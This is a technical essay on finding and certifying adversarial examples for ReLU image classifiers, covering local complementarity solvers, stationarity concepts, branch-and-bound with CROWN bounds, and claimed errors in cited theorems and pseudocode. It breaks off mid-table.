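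Restarts don't always help, though. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) compared iterative gradient attacks with the true nearest adversarial examples, found by an exact verifier. The attacks usually came close, but for the digit 9, on an adversarially trained network with $\ell_\infty$ distance, the exact results were 21% to 47% better. Gradient descent found the true optimum if it first took a small step from the original image toward it, but random initial steps made little difference. For such images $s$ may be so small that thousands of restarts are wasted, and a solver that takes different paths could be worth the computation.

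Tjeng and colleagues show where these failures are most likely. They grouped images by the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example and ran PGD once on each image from a random start. PGD nearly always succeeded when this distance was small, but its success rate dropped sharply as the distance approached the allowed radius. Because most images are easy to attack, a comparison over all images can make two attacks look equally good. The informative images are those whose $f^*$ is only slightly below zero.

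Part of PGD's gap may also come simply from its fixed step size. If the minimum lies at a kink and PGD moves each pixel by a fixed step $\eta$, it jumps back and forth across the kink, and its best point can be $\eta/2$ away from the minimum in each pixel. Smaller steps reduce this error, and the linear program for the final activation pattern (step 8 of the procedure) can remove it if the kink borders that pattern's region. PGD followed by this linear program would be a much stronger baseline that takes little compute. If it closed most of the 0.2 gap, the local solver's advantage would come from converging more precisely, not from finding better regions.

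### Stronger attacks

Plain PGD is no longer the usual standard. *AttackBench* (2024) uses the term "fixed-budget" for attacks on the fixed-radius problem, such as PGD, and "minimum-norm" for attacks on the minimum-distance problem. Yang and colleagues solved a minimum-distance problem but did not compare their results with any attack designed for it.

AutoAttack, a widely used package, contains attacks of both kinds. As Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) describe in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, it includes APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size; FAB, a minimum-norm attack that repeatedly linearizes the decision boundary; and Square Attack, a gradient-free random search. Neither GAMS nor Li and colleagues compare their local solver with AutoAttack, although both published years after its release.

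An experiment in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* (2022) gives an idea of how much such attacks miss. For each of several small networks, Zhang, Wang and colleagues first ran AutoAttack and two forms of PGD, each with 1,000 steps and 500 restarts, on all 10,000 test images of MNIST or CIFAR-10. They then tried to prove the surviving images safe. The hard cases were the images they could neither attack nor prove safe. They tried a MIP and their own branch-and-bound attack on these, with a limit of one hour per image. The times below are averages over runs that didn't reach the limit.

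| Network | Successful standard attacks | Hard cases | Attacks found by MIP | Attacks found by branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | 1,576 | 47 | 20 (66 s) | 20 (36 s) |
| MNIST B | 2,271 | 616 | 20 (2,210 s) | 32 (167 s) |
| CIFAR-10 C | 1,664 | 151 | 3 (989 s) | 3 (55 s) |
| CIFAR-10 D | 1,643 | 265 | 1 (867 s) | 1 (96 s) |
| CIFAR-10 E | 2,069 | 914 | 3 (1,852 s) | 6 (108 s) |
| CIFAR-10 F | 4,207 | 1,207 | 9 (938 s) | 26 (66 s) |

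On these six adversarially trained networks, the standard attacks found 13,430 adversarial examples and branch and bound added 88, or 0.7%. Standard attacks with many restarts miss few of the examples that existing attacks can find. The true share they miss may be higher, because 3,112 hard cases remained unresolved after the branch-and-bound attack. Among the other attacks tried on the hard cases, FAB found no adversarial examples, a more compute-intensive version of AutoAttack found two, and Square Attack found seven.

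The branch-and-bound attack searches over activation patterns instead of pixels. It fixes some neurons as on or off, computes a lower bound for each case on a GPU, and continues with the cases whose bounds are most negative. It also collects near misses, which are inputs with a small positive margin. The attack can keep neurons fixed if their states agree across the near misses, and a small MIP chooses the states of the others. On MNIST B, the branching search found six adversarial examples by itself and 31 when combined with the MIPs around near misses.

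Zhang and colleagues also started PGD from the near misses and found it didn't help, because PGD or stronger attacks had already optimized those points. A local solver might get stuck at them for the same reason. It would differ from PGD mainly if it began with a large $\varepsilon$ in $pq \le \varepsilon$, which smooths the kinks, or if it started from a different point.

The attack often takes minutes per image, and Zhang and colleagues recommend it only after faster attacks have failed. Zhang notes in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks*, the slides for a talk on the paper, that the attack is now part of the verifier α,β-CROWN. Li and colleagues cite the attack, and Huan Zhang is an author of both papers, but they do not compare it with the local solver in their experiments. The hard cases would be a good test, because any adversarial example found there would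 be one that 500 restarts of PGD had missed.

In *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, Croce and Hein (2018) had already proposed searching linear regions directly as an alternative to mixed-integer methods, which did not scale to large networks. They also expected this search to be less vulnerable to defenses that interfere with gradients.

### What a constrained solver adds and what it costs

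Liang and colleagues tested PyGRANSO, a general-purpose solver, on much larger networks. It handles functions with kinks directly, so it needs no complementarity constraints, and it builds an approximate Hessian from PyTorch gradients. To speed it up, they combined thousands of pixel limits into one constraint and tried several random starts, continuing only the most promising one.

The table shows the percentage of images that a network still classifies correctly after the attack, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. The first two columns of results combine attacks with two different loss functions, and the last combines all four runs. ImageNet-100 is a set of larger photographs from 100 classes.

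| Images and limit | APGD | PyGRANSO | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ up to 0.5 | 80.92 | 80.87 | 80.77 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ up to 0.03 | 67.33 | 68.17 | 67.26 |
| ImageNet-100, $\ell_2$ up to 4.7 | 40.86 | 40.60 | 40.46 |
| ImageNet-100, $\ell_\infty$ up to 0.016 | 45.20 | 47.72 | 45.12 |

For ordinary balls, the constrained solver reduces the accuracy by another 0.07 to 0.4 percentage points and takes about ten times as long as APGD. The result also depends heavily on the scale of the objective. When PyGRANSO used cross-entropy, a common training loss, CIFAR-10 accuracy for the $\ell_\infty$ ball was 88.71%, only slightly below the 90.81% without an attack. When it used the margin, accuracy fell to 68.20%. Liang and colleagues attribute the failure with cross-entropy to gradients that grow with the loss and overwhelm the constraints. The NLP models of GAMS and of Li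 and colleagues avoid this problem because they minimize the margin.

The minimum-distance problem suits a constrained solver better. On 88 CIFAR-10 images, PyGRANSO found an average $\ell_1$ distance of 12.02, compared with 13.92 for FAB, and ran faster. The average $\ell_2$ distances were 1.00 for PyGRANSO and 1.02 for FAB, and the $\ell_\infty$ averages were equal.

The benefit is largest when the allowed set isn't a simple ball. PGD's projection is easy to compute for a box but has no simple formula for most other sets, such as the images within a given perceptual distance of the original. This distance compares the internal features that a second network computes for two images. On the ImageNet-100 validation images, PyGRANSO with the margin found an adversarial example within the perceptual limit for every image. A projection method designed for this distance succeeded on 38.5% of the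 images, and the best penalty method succeeded on 97.0%.

IPOPT and CONOPT have the same advantage when the problem has extra constraints, such as limits on the differences between neighboring pixels. Unlike PyGRANSO, they need the complementarity encoding for a ReLU network, so the optimization model grows with every unstable neuron. Liang and colleagues attacked a deep convolutional network, while the largest network in the three experiments above has two hidden layers of 256 neurons.

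Constrained solvers such as PyGRANSO and IPOPT also check stationarity and constraint violation, so a user can tell whether a search has converged. AutoAttack instead stops each APGD run after 100 iterations by default. When Liang and colleagues allowed more iterations, APGD often found its best result after the 100th, and the number it needed varied widely between images.

Solves on the small MNIST network of Li and colleagues took 1.36 seconds on average. At that rate, checking all nine wrong classes from a single start for the full test set of 10,000 images would take about 34 hours without parallel runs.

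## What a local optimum shows and what it does not

The small gaps above come from networks on which an exact solver could find the true minimum. On larger networks, often the only evidence is the solver's report that it found a locally optimal point. That point may not be a local minimum, and even a local minimum may lie far above $f^*$. A positive margin at the point also doesn't rule out an adversarial example elsewhere in the allowed region. In all three cases, the forward-pass margin is still a valid upper bound on $f^*$, but only an upper bound.

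### Stationary points that are not minima

A solver stops when its current point satisfies first-order conditions to within a tolerance. MPCCs have several versions of these conditions, which differ only in how they treat biactive neurons.

B-stationarity (B for Bouligand) is the version a user wants. At a B-stationary point, no small move that satisfies all constraints, including the complementarity constraints, lowers the objective to first order. A ReLU network's margin is affine on each linear region, so the first-order change is exact for a short enough move. Over an $\ell_\infty$ or $\ell_1$ ball, the B-stationary points of the margin problem are therefore exactly its local minima.

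The other versions use the signs of multipliers. Let $\nu_p$ and $\nu_q$ be the multipliers of $p \ge 0$ and $q \ge 0$ for one neuron. If the neuron is on, $\nu_p = 0$, and if it is off, $\nu_q = 0$. If it is biactive, both can be nonzero. *Piecewise M-Stationarity and Convergence of a Bounding Algorithm for Mathematical Programs* (2026) lists the sign conditions that each version imposes in this case.

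In the running example, both neurons are biactive at $x = 0$. Setting the derivatives of the Lagrangian to zero there gives

$$\nu_{p_1} = -0.4 - t, \qquad \nu_{q_1} = t, \qquad \nu_{p_2} = -0.8 - t, \qquad \nu_{q_2} = t,$$

where $t$, the multiplier of both linear equations, can be any number.

| Stationarity | Condition on each biactive pair | Values of $t$ that satisfy it at $x = 0$ |
|---|---|---|
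| Weak | none | all |
| A (Abadie) | at least one multiplier is nonnegative | $t \ge 0$ or $t \le -0.8$ |
| C (Clarke) | the product is nonnegative | $-0.4 \le t \le 0$ |
| M (Mordukhovich) | both are nonnegative, or at least one is zero | $t = 0$ |
| Strong | both are nonnegative | none |

With $t = 0$, the four multipliers are −0.4, 0, −0.8 and 0, so $x = 0$ is M-stationary. The margin is also at its highest there over the whole range. It falls at a rate of 0.4 to the right and 0.8 to the left, so the point is neither B-stationary nor strongly stationary.

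Strong stationarity always implies B-stationarity, according to *Local Convergence Results for Sequential Quadratic Programming with Complementarity Constraints* (2026). The converse needs a condition called MPCC-LICQ, which requires the gradients of the active constraints to be linearly independent, counting both $p = 0$ and $q = 0$ for each biactive neuron. Each of the weaker versions of stationarity in the table can hold at a point that still has a descent direction.

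A network with duplicate neurons shows why the condition matters. The function $2\operatorname{ReLU}(x) - \operatorname{ReLU}(x)$ equals $\operatorname{ReLU}(x)$, so it has a local minimum at $x = 0$. If the encoding gives each of the two terms its own pair, the derivative with respect to $x$ forces $\nu_{q_1} + \nu_{q_2} = 0$. Strong stationarity requires the multipliers at this point to be nonnegative, so both must be zero, but then $\nu_{p_2} = -1$. The local minimum is therefore not strongly stationary. *A Lasry-Lions envelope approach for mathematical programs with complementarity constraints* (2025) equates strong stationarity with the standard KKT conditions, so a solver that stops only when those conditions hold exactly would never stop at this minimum.

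Relaxing the product constraint can cause the opposite error. *A Globally Convergent Method for Computing B-stationary Points of Mathematical Programs* (2025) notes that regularization methods may converge to points that are not strongly stationary, even when the constraint gradients are independent. In the running example, the relaxed problem has a stationary point at the peak $x = \sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$. The multipliers there correspond to $t = -4/15$ for every $\varepsilon$, so as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, these peaks converge to $x = 0$ with multipliers that satisfy the Clarke condition.

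A descent method moves away from this peak on both sides, so it would stop there only if it started there. With hundreds of pixels, a point can be a minimum along most directions and a maximum along a few, and a solver can reach such a point more easily than a peak. Chehade and colleagues say they added a second stage to their local solve because of spurious stationary points that have descent directions. The experiments in the previous section report objective values but not the type of stationarity, so it is unclear how often solvers stop at such points on real networks.

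### A theorem that holds in one direction

The gray-box and complementarity formulations describe the same function, and Yang and colleagues state a theorem that their stationary points also correspond. In the gray-box formulation, which embeds the network as a function, a point is stationary when the generalized gradient of the problem contains zero. By the theorem, this happens if and only if the corresponding point of the MPCC is strongly stationary, provided that every combination of on and off states for the biactive neurons occurs somewhere near the point.

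The running example doesn't meet this assumption at $x = 0$, because no input switches both neurons on. The assumption holds for a single neuron, as when minimizing $-\operatorname{ReLU}(x)$ for $-1 \le x \le 1$. At $x = 0$, the slope is 0 on the left and −1 on the right, so the generalized gradient is the interval from −1 to 0. This interval contains zero, so the embedded condition holds.

The MPCC minimizes $-p$ subject to $x = p - q$, $p, q \ge 0$ and $pq = 0$. The derivative of the Lagrangian with respect to $x$ gives $\nu_q = 0$, and the derivative with respect to $p$ then gives $\nu_p = -1$. Because the neuron is biactive, strong stationarity requires both multipliers to be nonnegative. The point is therefore stationary for the embedded problem but not strongly stationary for the MPCC, so the "if and only if" claim is wrong. The point isn't a local minimum either, since increasing $x$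 lowers the objective.

The error lies in the last step of the proof. For a biactive neuron, let $g$ be the rate at which the objective changes with the neuron's output. Each element of the generalized gradient assigns the neuron a slope $\kappa$ between 0 and 1, and the matching multipliers are

$$\nu_q = \kappa g, \qquad \nu_p = (1 - \kappa)\,g .$$

The proof assumes these multipliers satisfy strong stationarity without checking their signs. When $g$ is negative, neither multiplier can be positive. But their product, $\kappa(1-\kappa)g^2$, is never negative, which is the Clarke condition. Conversely, any two multipliers that sum to $g$ and have a nonnegative product can be written as $\kappa g$ and $(1-\kappa)g$. Replacing strong stationarity with Clarke stationarity makes the theorem correct.

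Strong stationarity still implies embedded stationarity, as the theorem states. The converse, which a gray-box user would want, fails. Even a solver that could test the generalized gradient exactly would establish only Clarke stationarity, which the highest point of the running example also satisfies.

The counterexample applies to the definitions in the 2021 preprint. The abstract of the December 2022 journal version by Yang and colleagues also describes a correspondence between stationarity in the two problems, but does not specify the type of stationarity.

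The assumption about neighboring regions is necessary too. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with $\operatorname{ReLU}(x) - \operatorname{ReLU}(x)$, which is zero everywhere although a layer-by-layer calculation produces nonzero slopes at $x = 0$. Adding $0.5x$ gives a function with slope 0.5 everywhere and no stationary point inside the range. But if each ReLU has its own pair, the multipliers $(\nu_p, \nu_q)$ at $x = 0$ can be $(0.5, 0.5)$ for the first neuron and $(0, -1)$ for the second, which makes the point M-stationary. The point meets these weaker stationarity conditions even though the encoding has the right values at every input. The assumption can also fail at the origin in networks without biases, and it always fails where there are more biactive neurons than inputs.

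### How hard it is to test a point

Checking stationarity takes one gradient for a smooth function, but it can be intractable for piecewise-affine functions, which include ReLU margins. In *Testing Approximate Stationarity Concepts for Piecewise Affine Functions*, Tian and So (2025) prove that deciding whether a given point is a local minimum is strongly co-NP-hard, and deciding whether it is Clarke stationary is strongly NP-hard. "Strongly" means that the problem stays hard even if all the numbers in it are small. Both tests remain hard even if they only check whether zero is within a distance $\varepsilon < 1/2$ of the relevant set of slopes.

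These results concern checking a point already found. Local minimality can be tested efficiently for polynomials of degree three or less, but the problem becomes hard at degree four. Piecewise-affine functions have degree at most one on every piece, so the difficulty of the test comes entirely from how the pieces meet.

A small input dimension makes it easier to test whether a point is a local minimum, but only to a limited extent. In *Parameterized Complexity of Stationarity Testing for Piecewise-Affine Functions and Shallow CNN Losses*, Ye (2026) studies how the running time depends on the input dimension $d$. For functions written as a maximum of minimums of affine functions, an algorithm can decide whether a point is a local minimum in time $s^{O(d)}$, where $s$ is the length of the problem's description. Ye also proves that no deterministic algorithm can have an exponent that grows more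 slowly than $d$, assuming that finding $k$ mutually connected points in a graph needs an exponent that grows in proportion to $k$. For an input of 784 pixels, the $s^{O(d)}$ bound is too large to be of practical use.

In October 2026, an internal OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption that a standard logic problem takes exponential time. Some lower bounds of this kind depend on that assumption. Ye's bounds rest on the graph assumption, which the refutation doesn't contradict. The NP-hardness results are also unaffected, because the algorithm behind the refutation is subexponential but not polynomial. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* points out that the result therefore doesn't settle whether P equals NP.

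For an attack on a network, the difficulty of deciding whether a point is a local minimum depends more on the number of biactive neurons than on the number of pixels. Step 8 of the procedure decides this by solving one linear program for each activation pattern that meets at the point, so the hard cases must have many biactive neurons.

The subgradient method follows one of the available slopes at each step. Running it for longer doesn't replace a test for stationarity, because no fixed number of steps guarantees that it comes close to a stationary point. Tian and So cite a result that, for any number of steps, any step sizes and any starting point, there is a piecewise-affine function of just two variables on which every iterate stays away from approximately stationary points. The function can be chosen to be bounded below, with slopes no steeper than 6.

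### Genuine local minima far above the true minimum

If the point is a genuine local minimum, it is also the global minimum for its activation pattern, provided that no neuron is biactive and a standard constraint qualification holds. This follows from Proposition 5.1 of Li and colleagues, which is used in step 8 of the procedure.

The proof is short. If no neuron is biactive, the solution determines a single activation pattern. Over an $\ell_\infty$ ball, fixing this pattern leaves a linear program, and any point that satisfies a linear program's KKT conditions is a global minimum.

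The proposition covers only one linear region. With 40 unstable neurons there can be $2^{40}$ activation patterns, or about 1.1 trillion, and the proposition doesn't compare the solution with solutions in the other regions. In the running example, both ends of the range satisfy the proposition, including $x = 1$, where the solver misses the adversarial example. If the weight of the second neuron were 100 instead of 0.8, the proposition would still hold at $x = 1$, but $f^*$ would be −99.5.

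Li and colleagues use the proposition to explain why their upper bounds are often tight. It explains why the solver reaches the bottom of the region where it stops, but not why that region should give a tight bound. The evidence for that is their comparison with the MIP, which is available only where the MIP can finish.

The CIFAR-10 solutions usually had fewer than five biactive neurons and never more than ten, typically at least 25 times fewer than the number of unstable neurons. These counts depend on a numerical tolerance that the paper doesn't state.

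Because few neurons are biactive, it is practical to check the solution locally with one linear program per pattern. The low counts also fit the geometry of the problem. At a typical corner solution, the number of pixel values strictly between their limits equals the number of biactive neurons. With 3,072 inputs and four biactive neurons, about 3,068 values would be at their limits.

But a low count of biactive neurons is not evidence that the solution is close to $f^*$, because a poor local minimum can have as few as the global one. Almost every input has none, since the kinks take up no volume in the input space. For example, the clean image and a random point in the ball will usually have none.

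### Flat regions

A network's output can also be constant over part of the allowed set. Consider the margin

$$f(x) = 0.5 - 2\operatorname{ReLU}(x - 0.5), \qquad -1 \le x \le 1 .$$

The margin equals 0.5 everywhere to the left of $x = 0.5$ and then falls to −0.5 at $x = 1$. Every input with $x < 0.5$, which is 75% of the range, is a local minimum because no nearby input has a lower margin. The gradient there is zero, so PGD doesn't move, and the KKT conditions of the exact problem hold immediately. The neuron is off and not biactive, so Proposition 5.1 also applies.

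A large $\varepsilon$ in the relaxed product constraint can help here, because the smoothed ReLU has a nonzero slope even where the true ReLU is flat. At $x = 0$, the relaxed margin falls at a rate of about 0.76 for $\varepsilon = 1$, but only 0.00008 for $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$.

Large classifiers rarely have a margin that is constant in every pixel, but minimizing the probability of the correct class instead of the margin can create a nearly flat region. With two classes, this probability is $1/(1 + e^{-f})$, where $f$ is the margin, and its derivative with respect to $f$ is approximately $e^{-f}$ when $f$ is large. At a margin of 20, the derivative is about $2 \times 10^{-9}$, below IPOPT's default tolerance of $10^{-8}$. The solver could then stop at the clean image and report success, even though the gradient of the margin there is not close to zero.

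### What repeated failures are worth

A single positive result therefore proves very little, and the usual response is to try more starting points. Suppose that a share $v$ of all starts leads to an adversarial example. If someone draws $N$ starts independently, the probability that every one of them misses is

$$(1 - v)^N .$$

For $v = 0.05$ and $N = 50$, this probability is about 8%. The table gives it for other values, including the 1,024 starts that the GAMS example provides for.

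| Share $v$ of successful starts | 10 starts | 50 starts | 1,024 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 8% | almost 0 |
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 0.003% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 36% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 90% |

The share of starts that would succeed, $v$, is unknown. After $N$ failures and no successes, one can say with 95% confidence that $v$ is below roughly $3/N$, which is 6% for 50 starts and 0.3% for 1,024, but not that it is zero.

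How much the failures should reassure someone depends on what $v$ would be if an attack existed. If someone initially thinks there is a 50% chance that an attack exists, 50 failures lower that probability to 7% if $v$ would be 5%, but only to 49% if $v$ would be 0.1%.

Very small values of $v$ are plausible with many pixels. If a solver reaches the attack only when 20 particular pixels start in the correct half of their ranges, about one random start in a million succeeds. The value of $v$ also depends on how starts are chosen. In the flat example above, PGD never reaches the attack from starts between −0.5 and 0.5, so $v$ is zero for those starts and repeating the run does not help. Starts drawn from the whole range succeed a quarter of the time. The network with four layers of 40 neurons in the GAMS experiment was easy by comparison, since the second run found an attack.

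### LEVIS and the safe radius

The same problem is more serious when a local solution serves as a safety guarantee. LEVIS (Chehade et al., ICML 2025) takes the distance to the nearest adversarial example it finds and treats the ball of that radius as safe.

One version of the algorithm, LEVIS-α, moves the center of the ball to the average of several adversarial points found in different directions, until the ball touches the boundary of the safe region on two sides. LEVIS-β collects many balls to cover more of the region. Both require each ball's radius to be correct.

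For networks with fewer than 100 neurons, Chehade and colleagues find the nearest adversarial example with a full MIP, which gives a proved radius. For image classifiers, they use the two-stage method described earlier, which runs a local solve with IPOPT and then solves a reduced MIP over the biactive neurons with all others fixed.

| Dataset | Full MIP with CROWN bounds | Two-stage method | Speedup | Optimality gap |
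|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10.48 s | 1.34 s | 7.82 times | 0.004 |
| CIFAR-10 | 17.47 s | 5.96 s | 2.93 times | 0.0009 |

The gaps are small, but Chehade and colleagues don't say whether they are absolute or relative. This matters because most of the MNIST balls found by LEVIS-β had radii below 0.07. An absolute error of 0.004 would be about 6% of a radius of 0.07, while a relative error of 0.004 would be 0.4%. They also don't make clear how many images the results cover. The appendix names one MNIST starting image, the first in the test set.

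The networks may be smaller than the paper's figure of 894 neurons suggests. The appendix describes an MNIST network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 50 neurons and ten outputs. These add up to 894, so the MNIST network probably has only 100 ReLUs. That figure can't include the CIFAR-10 network's inputs, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values.

The running example shows how the two-stage method can overstate the safe radius. If $x$ may take any value, the nearest adversarial example is at $x = -0.625$, but a local solve that starts on the right stops at $x = 1.25$. Neither neuron is biactive there, so the reduced MIP has no binary variables and returns the same distance, 1.25. A ball with this radius contains every adversarial example between −1.25 and −0.625.

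When some neurons are biactive, the reduced MIP improves on the local solve. It searches every activation pattern that meets at the solution, so it can escape a stationary point that is not a local minimum. However, it can't move to a region where a fixed neuron has switched.

Chehade and colleagues state that their result is globally optimal if all inputs in the ball keep the fixed neurons in the states they have at the solution. The reduced MIP then covers every pattern in the ball, so no closer adversarial example exists. The condition is false in the running example because both neurons switch at the center of the ball.

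The condition holds only if every neuron that changes state within the ball is biactive at the solution, and the low counts from Li and colleagues suggest that this is rare. Bounds on each neuron over the whole ball can confirm the condition by showing that all the fixed neurons are stable there. If the bounds don't show this, the radius is still only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, whereas a claim of safety requires a lower bound.

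A ball can still be safe when the condition fails. If the local solve had found $x = -0.625$, the radius would be correct even though both neurons switch inside the ball. But a distance found by a search proves that the ball is safe only if a separate argument shows that the distance is the global minimum. Computing the small gaps in the table required running the full MIP, which the two-stage method is meant to avoid.

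Chehade and colleagues describe the balls from LEVIS-β as exactly verified, including those for MNIST, but for the image classifiers this claim depends on the condition. Their main text also states a theorem that LEVIS-α converges for any bounded safe region, but their proof in the appendix assumes the region is convex. They note there that in a nonconvex region the algorithm can move back and forth between two parts without converging.

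### Crossing into neighboring regions

A local solver stays in the linear region where it stops because moving in any direction at first raises the margin. A search over regions can continue from there. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (Xu, Vaughan and colleagues, 2021) describes such a search, which eventually visits every linear region in a convex set of inputs.

For one hidden layer, each region is defined by a set of linear inequalities, one per neuron, and changing a neuron's state reverses its inequality. The search starts in the region that contains the original input. For each neuron that can switch within the allowed set, it reverses that neuron's inequality and uses a linear program to check whether any input satisfies the new set of inequalities. If one does, the neighboring region exists and joins a queue. The search then repeats these steps for the next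 region in the queue, keeping a record of the patterns of neuron states it has checked. With several hidden layers, it explores the regions of the first layer and, inside each of them, the smaller regions that the next layer creates.

A linear program gives the smallest margin in each region. Once the queue is empty, the lowest of these values is $f^*$, and if it is positive, the set contains no adversarial example for the chosen wrong class. If the search stops early, its result is only another upper bound on $f^*$.

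In the running example, both neurons switch at the same input. Starting from the region on the right, the search reverses one inequality and finds a region that consists only of the point $x = 0$, with a margin of 0.5. Reversing the other inequality leads to the region on the left, where the linear program finds the adversarial example. A method that moved to a neighbor only if the neighbor's lowest margin was below 0.1 would not get past $x = 0$.

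Xu and colleagues also adapt the search to the minimum-distance problem. Whenever the search finds a closer adversarial example, it shrinks the allowed set to a ball around the original input with that distance as its radius, since no point outside the ball can be closer. Once it has visited all the remaining regions, the smallest distance found is the global minimum. A good local solution makes the first ball smaller and can save much of the work. If the search finishes, it would supply the proof of global optimality that LEVIS's two-stage method lacks.

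A search that visits every linear region can finish on small networks. In the square that Xu and colleagues examined, a network with two inputs and one hidden layer of 20 neurons had 91 regions, and one with hidden layers of 10 and 5 neurons had 41. In the worst case, the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of neurons that switch inside the allowed set. With 784 inputs and 40 such neurons in the first layer, all $2^{40}$ on/off patterns could occur. At one millisecond per linear program, visiting them all would take about 35 years.

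A partial search takes much less computation. A region with 40 unstable neurons has at most 40 neighbors that differ in one neuron, so checking them all takes at most 40 linear programs. At most 780 more regions differ in two neurons, and at most 9,880 more differ in three. Such a search can find a better region near where the solver stopped, which repeated starts might miss, but it excludes every attack that requires switching more neurons than the search covers.

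## Pairing the upper bound with a certified lower bound

A partial search over linear regions leaves open what happens in the regions it hasn't reached. A certified lower bound covers all of them at once. If a local solve gives the upper bound $\bar u$ and another method proves the lower bound $\underline l$, then

$$\underline l \le f^* \le \bar u ,$$

and the local solution is at most $\bar u - \underline l$ above the true minimum. In the running example, a linear relaxation proves a lower bound of −0.3. A solve that ends at $x = 1$ gives an upper bound of 0.1, so $f^*$ lies between −0.3 and 0.1 and the search should continue. A solve that ends at $x = -1$ gives −0.3, which equals the lower bound, so that point is the global minimum.

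### Linear bound propagation

CROWN, the method behind many current verifiers, looks for a linear function of the input that never exceeds the margin. It starts at the output, where the margin is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs, and works backward. For an unstable neuron with weight $w_j$ and pre-activation bounds $[l_j, u_j]$, it replaces the ReLU by a straight line:

$$w_j \hat z_j \ge w_j\,\alpha_j z_j \ \text{ if } w_j \ge 0, \qquad w_j \hat z_j \ge w_j\,\frac{u_j(z_j - l_j)}{u_j - l_j} \ \text{ if } w_j < 0 .$$

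The slope $\alpha_j$ can be any number from 0 to 1. Each $z_j$ is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, so the same replacement can be repeated layer by layer back to the input. This gives $f(x) \ge a^\top x + c$. The minimum of the right-hand side over an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius $\delta$ around $x_0$ is $a^\top x_0 + c - \delta\|a\|_1$, so no optimization solver is needed.

Both weights in the running example are negative, so both neurons get the upper line, $h_1 \le (x+1)/2$ and $h_2 \le (1-x)/2$. This gives

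$$f(x) \ge 0.5 - 0.2(x+1) - 0.4(1-x) = -0.1 + 0.2x ,$$

which is −0.3 at $x = -1$.

CROWN chooses the slopes $\alpha_j$ by a simple rule. Since every choice gives a valid bound, α-CROWN improves the slopes by gradient ascent. β-CROWN also uses the constraints in subproblems that fix some neurons as on or off. If a neuron must be on, then $z_j \ge 0$, so subtracting $\beta z_j$ with $\beta \ge 0$ from a lower bound keeps it valid. For example, if the linear bound is $0.1 + 0.4x$ on the range from −1 to 1 and the subproblem requires $x \ge 0$, ignoring the requirement gives a lower bound of −0.3, while subtracting $0.4x$ raises it to 0.1.

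On larger problems the lines are often too loose. In the MNIST experiment above, α-CROWN's bound at radius 0.1 was 35.5 below $f^*$ on average, so a single pass would leave a large gap however good the upper bound is.

### Branch and bound on two neurons

Branch and bound tightens the lower bound by splitting the problem on an unstable neuron into two subproblems, one where the neuron is on and one where it is off. The neuron is linear in each subproblem, so its linear relaxation is exact.

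The running example needs no splits, so consider a network with two inputs between −1 and 1 and the margin

$$f(x) = 2.5 - \operatorname{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \operatorname{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) .$$

Both pre-activations range from −2 to 2, so each output is at most $(z+2)/2$.

| Subproblem | Linear lower bound | Its minimum | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole problem | $0.5 - x_1$ | −0.5 | split neuron 1 |
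| Neuron 1 off | $1.5 - 0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$ | 0.5 | safe |
| Neuron 1 on | $1.5 - 1.5x_1 - 0.5x_2$ | −0.5 | split neuron 2 |
| Neuron 1 on, neuron 2 on | $2.5 - 2x_1$ | 0.5 | safe |
| Neuron 1 on, neuron 2 off | $2.5 - x_1 - x_2$ | 0.5 | safe |

The three subproblems that were not split further cover every input. The worst input lies in one of them, so the lower bound for the whole problem is the minimum of their bounds. It stays at −0.5 after the first split, because one half still has a bound of −0.5, and rises to 0.5 after the second. A local solve from $(0.5, 0)$ reaches $x_1 = 1$, where the margin is 0.5. This upper bound equals the lower bound, so $f^* = 0.5$.

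In the worst case, the tree has one such subproblem for every activation pattern, so the method is useful when most branches end early.

### How E-Globe combines the two bounds

Li and colleagues built their verifier, E-Globe, by adding the complementarity solve to this kind of search. It runs as follows:

1. α-CROWN computes the neuron bounds and a lower bound for the whole problem. If the lower bound is positive, the input is safe and the search ends.
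2. IPOPT solves the complementarity problem. If the margin is negative, the input it returns is an adversarial example and the search ends.
3. Otherwise, E-Globe takes the subproblem with the smallest lower bound and splits it on an unstable neuron.
4. β-CROWN computes a lower bound for each half. A half with a positive bound needs no more splits.
5. After a set number of these bound computations, IPOPT solves the complementarity problem again, restricted to the current subproblem.
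6. The search ends at a negative upper bound, a positive lower bound for the whole problem, a gap of at most $\varepsilon$, or an iteration limit.

This $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated gap between the bounds, not the $\varepsilon$ in $pq \le \varepsilon$.

IPOPT runs only occasionally because it is slow compared with β-CROWN, which can bound many subproblems in one batch on a GPU. Li and colleagues recommend spending about the same time on IPOPT as on β-CROWN. If one local solve takes as long as 12 bound computations, IPOPT would run once after every 12 of them.

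Splitting also helps the local solver. If a solve of the running example has stopped at $x = 1$, splitting on the first neuron creates a subproblem with $-1 \le x \le 0$. The margin there is $0.5 + 0.8x$, so a solve finds the adversarial example at $x = -1$. The other half still contains the local minimum at $x = 1$, so a solve there would normally return the same point. E-Globe solves whichever half is current when the counter runs out. It would probably be better to solve the half that excludes the last solution.

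### An error in the printed algorithm

The pseudocode updates the lower bound for the whole problem after each split by

$$\underline l \leftarrow \max\{\underline l,\ \underline l(\mathcal C^{(0)}),\ \underline l(\mathcal C^{(1)})\},$$

where $\mathcal C^{(0)}$ and $\mathcal C^{(1)}$ are the two halves. This is wrong, because a high bound on one half proves nothing about the other half. In the running example, the printed steps declare an unsafe input safe:

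| Step | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| α-CROWN on the whole problem | −0.3 | – |
| First local solve, which stops at $x = 1$ | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| Split on neuron 1: 0.1 for "on", −0.3 for "off" | | |
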